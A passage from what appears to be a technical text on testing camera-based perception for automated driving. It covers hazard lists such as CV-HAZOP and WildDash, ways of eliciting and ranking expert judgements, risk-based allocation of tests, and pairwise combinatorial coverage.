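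The KITTI figures are less reliable because the reference distances come from a laser scanner that has trouble with reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied a reference for 46 per cent of pixels overall but only 37 per cent in the hazard areas, so the hardest pixels may be missing from the comparison. The same problem arises whenever the reference sensor performs poorly in the same conditions as the system under test.

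The results are good evidence that experts using the list can identify difficult parts of an image. They are weaker evidence for the list itself, because the comparison was with random patches rather than areas chosen by experts without the list. An experienced engineer might pick out a blank wall without any guide words. The check also covered only hazards that happened to appear in the images, and it tested stereo matching, which is a different task from recognising a pedestrian.

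### A tailored list and its gaps

Analysts who applied the list to more data read the same general entry in different ways. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, a 2017 survey of 28 stereo data sets, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues therefore wrote a version for stereo matching in which each entry describes what an image must show. After leaving out most hazards that involve time, they started with about 750 entries. They cut these to 350 by removing the plainly irrelevant ones, then to 117 by merging duplicates and dropping extreme cases. They advise revising such a list after its first use, when misunderstandings come to light.

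Analysts then searched five groups of data sets for these 117 hazards, with at least two people examining each data set. An image was supposed to show the hazard over a large enough area (1/64 of the image, for example) and to have reference distances there. They found 48 of the hazards in at least one data set and 50 in none. They set aside other candidates because reference distances were missing, the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed. The missing cases included particles in only one half of the scene, dried mud on one lens, and one camera slightly out of focus. All three could occur on a real vehicle, but a developer relying on the public data would not have tested any of them.

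The survey also tested a range of stereo algorithms, including one based on a neural network. For every algorithm and data set, images with a listed hazard were more common among those where the algorithm got at least 20 per cent of the pixels wrong, and less common among those where it got fewer than 10 per cent wrong.

Using 13 images from Sintel, a data set made from an animated film, Zendel and colleagues compared hazard images with randomly chosen ones. Both separated good algorithms from bad about equally well, but the hazard images also gave clues to why an algorithm had failed. Expert selection may therefore add little when a team only wants to know which of two models is better, but it could help more when the team is looking for a weakness to repair.

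### WildDash and neural networks

In 2018 Zendel and colleagues used the list to build WildDash, a benchmark for networks that label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, person and so on. They could not find enough images for each hazard, and some hazards, such as motion blur and poor focus, look alike in a picture. So they combined the entries into ten groups. They collected frames from dashcam videos around the world and rated each frame "none", "low" or "high" for every group. The benchmark had 141 ordinary frames and 15 that a driving system should not be expected to understand, such as an aquarium.

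They scored the networks by intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the total of correct, wrongly included and missed pixels, and the final score is the average over the classes. The effect of a hazard is then the relative drop in the score. The published figures correspond to

impact = 1 − min(low, high) ÷ max(none, low),

where "none", "low" and "high" are the scores on frames with that rating. For overexposure the three scores were 32.2, 23.5 and 17.0, so the impact was 1 − 17.0 ÷ 32.2 = 0.47, a drop of 47 per cent.

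The formula can never give a negative result, even when a condition goes together with better performance. The network scored 30.4 on frames with severe occlusion (objects partly hidden by others) and 26.4 on frames without any, yet the formula gave occlusion a positive impact of 0.05. Small values are therefore weak evidence that a condition does harm.

In 2022 the group released WildDash 2, with more than 5,000 frames. They tested a network trained on another collection, Mapillary Vistas, before and after giving it further training that included WildDash 2 frames. The task this time was panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two neighbouring cars. The table gives the drop in score for each hazard group, in per cent:

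| Hazard group | 2018 network | 2022 network, before extra training | 2022 network, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 47 | 16 | 7 |
| Underexposure | 34 | 28 | 11 |
| Own bonnet in view | 32 | 9 | 6 |
| Blur | 17 | 23 | 16 |
| Lens distortion | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on windscreen | 12 | 29 | 26 |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Unusual road covering or appearance | 8 | 47 | 21 |
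| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 3 | 30 | 15 |

Seven of the ten differences had a p-value below 0.05 before the extra training, and four did afterwards. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least as large would arise less than 5 per cent of the time if the hazard had no effect. Many of the hazards that experts listed are therefore also associated with worse results from neural networks. The zero for lens distortion is weak evidence about its effect, since only about 0.1 per cent of the frames were strongly distorted.

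The order of the hazards was far less stable. Particles had the smallest impact in 2018 and the second largest in 2022, and the rank correlation between those two columns is about −0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The frames, task, score and network all changed between the two studies, so the comparison cannot show which change was responsible. The grouping of hazards may also have contributed. Zendel and his co-workers noted in 2018 that the particles group combined fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and they planned to split it.

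The two columns for 2022 allow a cleaner comparison because the frames, the score and the network design stayed the same. Extra training more than halved the drop for unusual road surfaces but hardly changed the drop for windscreens, which moved from third place to first. A team that set its priorities before the extra training would have ranked the wrong hazard first.

### Lists of triggering conditions under ISO 21448

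Carmakers that follow ISO 21448 draw up similar lists of potential triggering conditions. Zendel notes that a 2019 forerunner of the standard already covered overexposure and weather effects as "triggering events". The standard's guidance separates conditions that affect sensors from those that affect algorithms. Sensor conditions include weather, glare, poor reflections, mechanical disturbances such as a misaligned camera, and interference from other vehicles' radar or lidar. Algorithm conditions include road infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users, and unusual scenes such as construction sites or a driver going the wrong way. Another group covers foreseeable misuse by the vehicle's own driver.

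A CV-HAZOP entry can stop at a poor result from the vision algorithm, but an entry in a triggering-condition list must also describe how the vehicle behaves as a result. For example, the side of a plain white lorry trailer standing across the road has no texture, so stereo matching finds no distance there. If the planning software treats the missing data as free space, the car doesn't brake. If the car also has a lidar that measures the trailer, the lack of texture might cause no hazardous behaviour. The list therefore depends on the whole system, and engineers have to review it when they add or remove a sensor.

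CV-HAZOP also covers only light that a camera can receive. A team with radar on its vehicle needs a separate analysis of objects such as metal guard rails and tunnels, because they reflect radar waves in ways that have no counterpart in a camera image.

### Testing with and without a condition

Testers can check whether a listed condition affects the system by comparing performance with and without it, but the result also depends on which scenes they compare. WildDash compared frames that had a hazard with different frames that did not. Night frames may come from other countries, other cameras and busier streets than daytime frames, and any of these differences could change the score. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference in scores, but it does not show that darkness caused it.

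A paired test avoids much of this problem by using the same scene twice, changing only the suspected condition. Suppose a team renders 500 pedestrians in a simulator, once in clear air and once in fog, and runs the same detector on both versions:

| | Found in fog | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Found in clear air | 430 | 40 |
| Missed in clear air | 10 | 20 |

The false-negative rate is 6 per cent in clear air (30 of 500) and 12 per cent in fog (60 of 500). Only the 50 pedestrians with different outcomes carry information about the effect of fog. If fog made no difference, about 25 of them would be missed only in fog and 25 only in clear air. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance about once in 40,000 trials. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

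The calculation assumes the pedestrians are independent. If the 500 stood in only ten streets, the evidence would be weaker than calculated, because an odd background in one street could affect 50 pedestrians.

Obtaining the pairs is the hard part. Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of scenes from KITTI, includes versions in different weather. But simulated fog may lack features of real fog, so a detector might fail in one and not in the other. The Oxford RobotCar data set contains real recordings of the same route throughout the year, so buildings and junctions match across seasons, but cars and pedestrians do not. On a test track, engineers can leave a dummy in place and switch the lighting or a fog machine on and off, which gives close matches with real sensors but only for a few scenes.

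A single comparison between "fog" and "no fog" also does not show how much fog makes an algorithm fail. Zendel and colleagues recommend test data in which a hazard grows step by step, so that testers can find where the algorithm starts to fail. A team could, for example, repeat the fog test at visibilities of 400, 200, 100 and 50 metres. If the false-negative rate stayed at 6 per cent down to 200 metres and then rose sharply, the team would know where to place the boundary between two values of the context dimension and where to run further tests.

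Testing every entry this way is rarely practical. For each hazard, 300 labelled objects are enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, but the 289 hazards relevant to stereo matching would then need 86,700 objects. With 4,000 objects, each hazard would get about 14.

### What the lists leave out

Each CV-HAZOP entry records a meaning, a consequence and an example, but not how often the condition occurs or how serious the result would be, so the list doesn't show which conditions to test first. An oil slick with coloured rings and a low sun each get one entry, although most drivers meet a low sun far more often. Experts can rank the conditions on a list by scoring their frequency and severity, and measurements can later change the experts' choices, as happened in a study of lidar.

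The list may also be incomplete despite its length. The analysts considered every combination of their 52 parameters and 17 guide words, but they chose the parameters themselves, and Zendel warns that too few parameters for a location will probably leave gaps. A combination also yields an entry only if a contributor can think of a meaning for it. If a data set is said to cover 70 per cent of the relevant hazards, that figure includes only hazards on the list, and nobody knows how many are missing. The group does not consider the list final and planned to update it with experience from tests and operation.

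The gaps are likely to be largest for the algorithm. One entry combines "part of" with the algorithm's models and lists wrong detections as the result of incomplete models. This is true of every trained network, but it does not help a tester choose which scene to try. An expert can work out in advance how rain and glare affect light, but a network's own weaknesses depend on its training.

Comparing the hazard lists of two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. If one team lists 100 hazards, another lists 80, and 60 appear on both lists, the second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. Assuming it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 80 ÷ 0.6 = 133 in total, and the two teams together have found 120 of them. The assumption is doubtful, because experts with similar training tend to think of the same hazards and overlook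 the same ones. Their lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of missing hazards is too low.

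## Turning expert judgement into a ranking

To rank the conditions on a hazard list, a team has to estimate how often each one occurs, how likely the model is to fail in it, and how much harm a failure would do. Before testing begins, the team has to rely on human judgement for much of this.

The quickest way to get a ranking is to ask a few engineers in a meeting, but their answers can be badly biased. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), written for health-care decisions, describes several causes. People often judge how probable an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, so an engineer who has just read about a robotaxi driving into smoke might rank smoke too high. People also fix on an initial number and adjust it too little. Those who want a particular result tend to overestimate its chances, so the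 people who trained a model may underestimate how often it will fail.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements and combining them, and it aims to limit these biases.

### An elicitation step by step

A team that wants to rank fog, glare and rain for a new pedestrian detector first needs a question with a measurable answer. "How important is fog?" means different things to different people. A better question is "Of 1,000 pedestrians 30 to 50 metres away, in daylight fog with a visibility of 100 metres, how many will the detector miss?" The question should use quantities the experts work with every day. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that unfamiliar ratios make questions much harder to answer.

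The team then chooses experts who know different things, for example an optical engineer, a test driver and the engineer in charge of the training data. Each expert answers alone and gives three numbers: a low value with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below it, a middle value that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is above it. They also write down their reasons.

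A facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. An invented panel might produce these results for fog, in missed pedestrians per 1,000:

| Expert | First answer (low, middle, high) | Reason | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical engineer | 40, 80, 200 | Contrast is low but not zero at 50 metres | 60, 140, 300 |
| Test driver | 20, 60, 150 | The previous car coped well in fog | 40, 110, 280 |
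| Data engineer | 100, 250, 400 | The training images contain almost no fog | 90, 220, 380 |

The data engineer knew something the other two did not, and they raised their estimates after reading it. If the three had voted on whether fog was a problem, the data engineer would probably have been outvoted.

The last step is to average the experts' answers. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the stated values, the revised answers imply chances of 72, 56 and 92 per cent that the detector misses more than 100 in 1,000, an average of 73 per cent. Doing the same for glare and rain gives the team three distributions to compare. If two of them overlap almost completely, the experts have not established an order, and the team should treat those conditions as tied.

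Experts can have trouble giving a range for a low miss rate. Hanea and Nane note that experts who estimate very small percentages sometimes give zero as their low value. Taken literally, this leaves a 1-in-20 chance of a negative miss rate. Thinking in frequencies, such as 3 missed pedestrians in 1,000, can help.

The team should record the questions, answers and reasons so that someone can check them against test results later. Health-care analysts often neglect this. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to a British health agency, 23 of which used expert elicitation. Only four of the appraisals gave specific details of the method.

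### The Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke methods

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compares three established methods in its *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014). They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and in who or what settles their disagreements:

| Method | Contact between experts | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
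| Delphi | Only through summaries of the group's answers | Repeated rounds, then an average in EFSA's version |
| Sheffield (SHELF) | Discussion with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke | None required | A weighted average, with weights from test questions |

The invented fog panel followed the Delphi method. Because the experts do not meet, a senior engineer cannot dominate the others, and a team can run the process by email. The classic version continues until the answers converge, but researchers disagree about what counts as consensus. According to Soares and colleagues, definitions for single values range from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. EFSA's version avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

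In the Sheffield method, experts also begin alone, but then meet to discuss why they differ. If they cannot agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. Discussion can resolve misunderstandings that written comments do not. For instance, two engineers might find that one had pictured a pedestrian in a reflective jacket and the other a pedestrian in black. The method needs an experienced facilitator, and a confident speaker can still sway the group.

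Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, tests the experts with "seed" questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The experts answer in the same three-number format. About nine in ten true values should lie between a well-calibrated expert's low and high values. Suppose there are ten seed questions. Expert A's ranges contain nine of the true values, four below the middle value and five above it. Expert B's ranges contain only four, two on each side of the middle value, with three true values below the range and three above.

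The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far from the expected proportions. It is about 0.68 for A and 0.002 for B, using an approximation that is rough for ten questions. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, since a range as wide as "between 0 and 1,000" can be right without being informative. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would receive more than 99 per cent of the weight.

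Good seed questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane consider forecasts from the same subject the most desirable, and past values from a neighbouring subject a last resort. Soares and colleagues describe a study of antibiotic resistance in which the ten seed questions were about the same resistance rates in earlier periods. A perception team could similarly ask about the previous detector's miss rates, provided the experts had not seen the results. Questions about tests of the new detector that finish soon after the session would be better still, but a team able to run ten such tests would already have part of its ranking from data.

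The seed questions also need to resemble the real ones. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities. An expert who can predict the miss rate in rain and the miss rate at night may therefore be poor at predicting the miss rate on rainy nights.

Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often perform well for best estimates, but that performance weights, which Cooke's method uses, are better for describing uncertainty. A team that only wants an initial testing order could reasonably start with equal weights. If the experts' ranges will decide how many tests each condition gets, overconfident experts do more harm, so the team has more reason to test the experts with Cooke's method.

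All three methods come from other fields. EFSA uses them for food safety, and *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) lists them as standard in EFSA's training, alongside a semi-formal method. *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview with Cooke, mentions early applications at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre, and influential work on nuclear risk in the 1990s. The questions transfer easily to perception because a miss rate is an uncertain quantity that someone can later measure. Experts' accuracy in other fields may not carry over, so the accuracy of perception experts has to be measured separately.

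### The analytic hierarchy process

Some teams want weights without asking for probabilities. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks experts to compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an expert judges glare to be 3 times as important as rain and 5 times as important as fog, and rain twice as important as fog. The answers go into a matrix in which each entry compares the row with the column:

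| | Glare | Rain | Fog | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Rain | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Fog | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the value for glare is ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.80, gives the weights.

The three judgements do not quite fit together. If glare is 3 times as important as rain, and rain is twice as important as fog, glare should be 6 times as important as fog, but the expert said 5. AHP measures such discrepancies with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of items, n, when the judgements fit perfectly and exceeds it otherwise. The consistency index is

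CI = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1).

Here λ is about 3.004, so CI is about 0.002. Dividing by 0.58, the average index for random 3 × 3 matrices, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. By the usual rule, ratios up to 0.1 are acceptable. If the expert had instead called fog twice as important as rain and kept the other two answers, the ratio would have been 0.14, and the facilitator should have asked the expert to review the answers.

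Weights can pass the consistency check and still be wrong. An expert who reversed all three judgements would get the same consistency ratio but rank fog first, with a weight of 0.58.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ranking n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten items and 1,225 for fifty. The hierarchy in the method's name reduces this number. If an engineer divides fifty conditions into five groups of ten, comparing the groups with one another and then the members within each group takes 235 comparisons.

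A more serious weakness is that "important" is ambiguous. An expert might call glare important because it is common, because the detector handles it badly or because it occurs at high speed, and the weight does not show which. Two experts can agree on a ratio of 3 for different reasons. The weights also depend on who is asked. *Assessing the Readiness of Greece for Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2020) used AHP to weight criteria for a country's readiness, but the only participants were the study's five authors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other experts would have chosen.

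### AHP in tests of lane detection

Unlike the elicitation protocols, AHP has already been used in perception testing. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Xia and colleagues used it to identify key factors and then generated combinatorial tests for a lane-detection algorithm.

*Test Scenario Design for Intelligent Driving System Ensuring Coverage and Effectiveness* describes this kind of procedure for a lane departure warning system, which alerts drivers who drift out of their lane. Engineers analyse which factors influence the system and use AHP to determine their importance. They use the results to define an index of how complex a test case is. A modified version of PICT, a tool for pairwise testing, then generates cases that cover combinations of values, favouring the more complex cases. The engineers group similar cases into longer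 scenarios and run the most complex first.

AHP therefore influences the content and order of the tests. The coverage requirement protects against some of the experts' mistakes, because a factor with a low weight still appears in combination with others. It does not cover factors that nobody included in the analysis.

The ordering assumes that a device malfunctions more easily in complex cases, as *Automatic Generation Method of Test Scenario for ADAS Based on Complexity* (2017) states openly. This is plausible, but a lane detector might also fail on a dry, empty road where the paint has worn away. Any index that only adds up the weights of single factors also cannot represent two conditions that are mild separately but severe together.

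Experiments can check for such interactions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which sensor specialists list factors that might affect the distance at which a sensor channel detects an object. The team first varies one factor at a time. Because the detection distance varies randomly, the team repeats the runs at each setting and fits a regression to the results. It treats a factor as influential if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect excludes zero. Varying one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions, so the team then tests all combinations of two settings per factor. That takes 8 combinations for three factors but 1,024 for ten, so the specialists help mainly by keeping the list short enough to test.

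### Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection

Risk scores separate the considerations that "importance" mixes together. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. A high rating for difficulty of detection means that the developer's existing checks would probably not catch the fault before it does harm.

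Consider two invented failures of a perception system:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian in dense fog | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Ghost object on a wet road causes mild braking | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

Because the scores are equal, a team working down the list would have no reason to test the fog first, even though the failure in fog could kill someone and the other would mostly annoy passengers.

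Multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they only express an order. A failure with an occurrence rating of 6 happens more often than one rated 2, but not necessarily three times as often. If 2 stands for once in 100,000 hours and 6 for once in 100 hours, the wet-road failure, rated 6, is a thousand times as frequent as a failure rated 2. Severity ratings have the same problem, since nobody has established that a 9 is three times as bad as a 3. The product can therefore overstate or understate the true difference between two risks, depending on how the team defined its scales.

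Small disagreements can also reorder the list. Adding one point to the occurrence rating raises the fog failure's score from 90 to 135, but the wet-road failure's score only from 90 to 105.

One remedy is to keep the ratings separate. In *Testing the Untestable*, Felderer describes classical risk-based testing of software, in which engineers place each item on a grid with the probability of a defect on one axis and its impact on the other. The grid has four fields, which determine how each item is tested. The missed pedestrian would fall under low probability and high impact. The ghost object would fall under high probability, and under high or low impact depending on where the team drew the line. The difference in severity would stay visible in the ratings. Another remedy is to replace the ratings with estimated quantities, such as misses per 1,000 pedestrians and encounters per 1,000 hours,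 which engineers can meaningfully multiply.

Both the product and the grid come from general engineering and software testing. A neural network has no list of parts or functions that fail separately, so the natural choice for perception teams that borrow these methods is to rate situations instead.

### Assigning test effort by risk

In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) base a strategy designed for perception in automated driving on situations. They start from the acceptable risk for the vehicle and break it down into numerical performance targets for individual deep-learning components. They then divide the possible inputs into areas along the dimensions of a fine-grained ODD, which they call a μODD. Because nobody can test every area fully, they distribute test effort according to the risk in each.

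The safety target for a vehicle affects how many tests its sensors need. As a simplified example, suppose a car with a camera and a lidar must overlook no more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and overlooks one only if both sensors miss. If the sensors fail independently and the lidar misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in clear air, the camera can also miss up to 1 in 100. If the lidar misses 1 in 10 in fog, the camera can miss only 1 in 1,000 there. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the camera meets its limit takes about 300 pedestrians without a miss in clear air and about 3,000 in fog.

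Fog affects both sensors, so it is doubtful that their failures are independent, and the real target might have to be stricter still. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly recommends keeping even a factor with a weak effect in the analysis if it influences several channels of a redundant system, because it could raise the overall risk.

To see how effort follows risk, take the invented detector and the budget of 4,000 labelled pedestrians from the first section. If all misses are equally harmful, the risk in each situation is proportional to its share of pedestrians multiplied by its miss rate:

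| Situation | Share of pedestrians | Estimated miss rate | Tests in proportion to use | Tests in proportion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 70% | 2% | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Day, rain | 18% | 5% | 720 | 900 |
| Night, dry | 10% | 7% | 400 | 700 |
| Night, rain | 2% | 50% | 80 | 1,000 |

The calculation allocates 1,000 pedestrians to rainy nights instead of 80. If a miss at night did twice as much harm as one by day, rainy nights would get about 1,400. Unlike a risk priority number, the calculation multiplies quantities that have units, and each factor can be challenged separately.

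The team needs miss rates before it has measured them. If the experts expected the detector to miss only 5 per cent of pedestrians on rainy nights, the same formula would assign that situation about 130 pedestrians. An underestimate therefore reduces the number of tests in the situation where they would have exposed the mistake. A team can reduce this danger by setting a minimum number of tests for every situation, or by using the high end of the experts' ranges instead of the middle, which gives more tests to conditions the experts are unsure about. It can later replace the estimates with test results.

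Schleiß and colleagues also address when to stop testing. They relate test coverage and confidence in the results to safety integrity levels, the grades that safety standards use to set how dependable a function must be. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, each higher level allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures per hour for a function in continuous use. Demonstrating the higher level by failure-free testing alone would take about ten times as much testing, so for the most demanding levels even a well-ranked test plan would need other evidence of safety, such as redundant sensors.

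## Covering combinations instead of ranking dimensions

Allocating tests by risk requires estimates of miss rates, and engineers find these easiest to make for one condition at a time. Some failures need two conditions together and leave no trace in the results for either one. Suppose a detector relies on the contrast between a pedestrian and the background, and a team tests 1,000 pedestrians in each of four combinations:

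| | Dark background | Light background | Both backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing | 20% missed | 2% missed | 11% missed |
| Light clothing | 2% missed | 20% missed | 11% missed |
| Both kinds of clothing | 11% missed | 11% missed | 11% missed |

The detector's average miss rate is the same for dark and light clothing, and for dark and light backgrounds. A team that ranked dimensions by their separate effects would put clothing and background at the bottom of its list and never find the combinations in which the detector misses one pedestrian in five.

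Advocates of even coverage choose tests so that every pair of values occurs at least once, even if the pair seems unimportant. This method, combinatorial testing, comes from conventional software. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors came from a single input or from two inputs together. If perception failures follow the same pattern, a fairly small set of tests could expose most of them.

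### Checking pairwise coverage by hand

Three dimensions with two values each have eight combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Time | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Urban |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Motorway |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Motorway |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Urban |

There are three pairs of dimensions (time and weather, time and road, weather and road), and each has four value pairs, which makes 12 value pairs in total. Each test covers three of them, and the four tests together cover each one exactly once. For example, rain and motorway occur together only in test 2.

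Triples are another matter. The table contains only four of the eight, so a detector that fails only on motorways on rainy nights would pass every test. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the general definition:

t-way coverage = value combinations of t dimensions that appear in the data ÷ all valid value combinations of t dimensions.

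The four tests have a 2-way (pairwise) coverage of 100 per cent and a 3-way coverage of 50 per cent.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the idea to image data under the name k-projection coverage. To project an image onto two dimensions is to look at its values on those two and ignore the rest. With 20 dimensions of three values each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, full combinations but only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs. There are 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260, which would be right if three dimensions had nine combinations instead of 27.)

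Cheng and his co-authors also let experts give each value a weight, which determines how many images it needs. For a pair, the two weights are usually multiplied. If night has a weight of 3, rain a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, the data set needs six images of rainy nights, three of dry nights, two of rainy days and one of a dry day. These add up to 12, and the other two pairs of dimensions need 8 and 6, for a total of 26. The four tests in the table supply 12 of these, so their weighted coverage is 46 per cent. A set of twelve well-chosen images would reach 100 per cent, because each image counts once for each pair of dimensions.

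### The Bosch study

In 2020 Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch applied pairwise testing to a simulated scene in which a child crosses the road at a junction in front of a car. A domain expert listed ten dimensions. Seven described the surroundings: time of day, haze or fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road and shadows on the road. The other three were whether the person was an adult or a child, whether they were walking, jogging or cycling, and how strongly they contrasted with the background.

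These dimensions have 11,520 combinations. The engineers then added one constraint, that a wet or icy street always produces reflections, which left 9,216. The free tool PICT covered all 321 remaining pairs of values in 21 tests. No tool could have used fewer than 20, because street condition has five values and time of day has four.

The number of tests rises quickly when a team wants to cover larger groups of dimensions. The last column again assumes 300 pedestrians per test, for a miss rate below 1 per cent:

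| Coverage | Tests | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21 | 6,300 |
| All triples | 73 | 21,900 |
| All groups of four | 210 | 63,000 |
| All groups of five | 544 | 163,200 |
| All 9,216 combinations | 9,216 | 2,764,800 |

Bosch already had eight scenarios for this scene. They contained only 14 of the full combinations but 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5 per cent), and PICT covered the remaining pairs with 15 more tests. The engineers also drew tests at random to imitate unplanned data collection, repeating each draw 100 times. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually covered every pair. Random selection therefore covers most pairs quickly, and a designed test set is mainly useful for the last few. Real driving would probably do worse than these random draws, since conditions such as ice are rare on the road.

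Adding a forgotten dimension can take few new tests. PICT produced 420 tests for a larger model of roads and lanes, which had 15 dimensions and 1.8 trillion combinations. The engineers then added road friction with four values. The set needed 63 more tests if all the old ones had normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random in them, although someone would still have had to label the friction in each test.

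A coverage percentage also doesn't show whether the gaps are trivial or serious. The group checked which of 34 object classes appeared in each image of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. The training images covered 89.8 per cent of pairs and the validation images 82.9 per cent. Many of the missing pairs involved labels that never change, such as the one for the recording car, which is in every picture. But the validation images also contained no tunnels, and that gap could be serious for a car that drives through them.

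The Bosch experiments measured coverage and did not run a detector on the 21 tests. They are good evidence that a small set can contain every pair, but they do not show that such a set finds more failures than 21 tests chosen by an expert. A failed test also needs follow-up to find the cause, which could be any of the 45 pairs in the test, a single value or a larger group.

### How many conditions a failure needs

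Evidence from a neighbouring field supports testing combinations but is less favourable to pairwise test sets. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer written questions about images. They altered the images in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 40 single alterations and 400 combinations of an altered image with an altered question. They ran all of these on each model, using 1,500 questions.

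For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that passed all 40 single tests failed in at least one combination, but fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on these questions failed. About 90 per cent of the failed tests failed again when rerun, so chance explains few of the failures.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations, and in their experiment setting priorities worked better than even coverage. Pairwise sets found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68 per cent, and ordering combinations by where other models had failed found about 80 per cent.

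The pairwise sets did poorly partly because the authors treated the type and strength of each image and question alteration as separate dimensions. This gave four dimensions, so a failure that needs mild blur and severe typing errors involves a combination of four values. If they had combined type and strength into one dimension for images and one for questions, the same failure would have involved only two values, but covering every pair would have taken all 400 tests. The guarantee from pairwise coverage therefore depends on how testers divide the conditions into dimensions. The results may also differ for road scenes, where all the conditions affect the sensors.

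Another approach is to test single conditions and pairs, then predict the results for larger combinations. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) first estimate accuracy as if conditions acted independently. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on enlarged images, 80 per cent with altered contrast and 70 per cent with blur, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 per cent of the time with all three. They check this multiplication against the pair tests, and because it often fails, they train a second model, a random forest, on the results for single conditions and pairs to predict the rest.

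Three alterations at six levels each (including "none") give 216 tests. One has no alteration, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two alterations and predicts the results of the other 125. It also stops a test early when additional images barely change the result. This reduced the number of images a traffic-sign classifier had to process from 2.7 million to 458,000.

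Across four image tasks and one language task, the error in predicted average accuracy was below 7 per cent. In the region where all three alterations were at level 3 or higher, from which the random forest had seen no examples, the largest error was 10.9 percentage points. The predictions can help find weak regions but are too inaccurate to support a safety claim. A classifier with a predicted accuracy of 95 per cent might be right only 84 per cent of the time, giving it an error rate of 16 per cent instead of 5. Predictions were less reliable for traffic signs and handwritten digits than for the other tasks. Arif and colleagues advise running some tests with three alterations when a team suspects that larger groups interact.

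Users still have to choose the alterations and decide which combinations are realistic. A camera might never produce an image that is enlarged, darkened and blurred.

### A railway without fog

Even perfect pairwise coverage misses conditions that are not on the list, as Sahu and Carlan found when they tried their version of defect-based testing. In their method, a team chooses a measure of data quality, such as projection coverage, and notes which kind of defect it can expose. The team then measures the data and adds images if the result falls short. It checks whether the new images make the network perform worse, and repeats the process with another measure.

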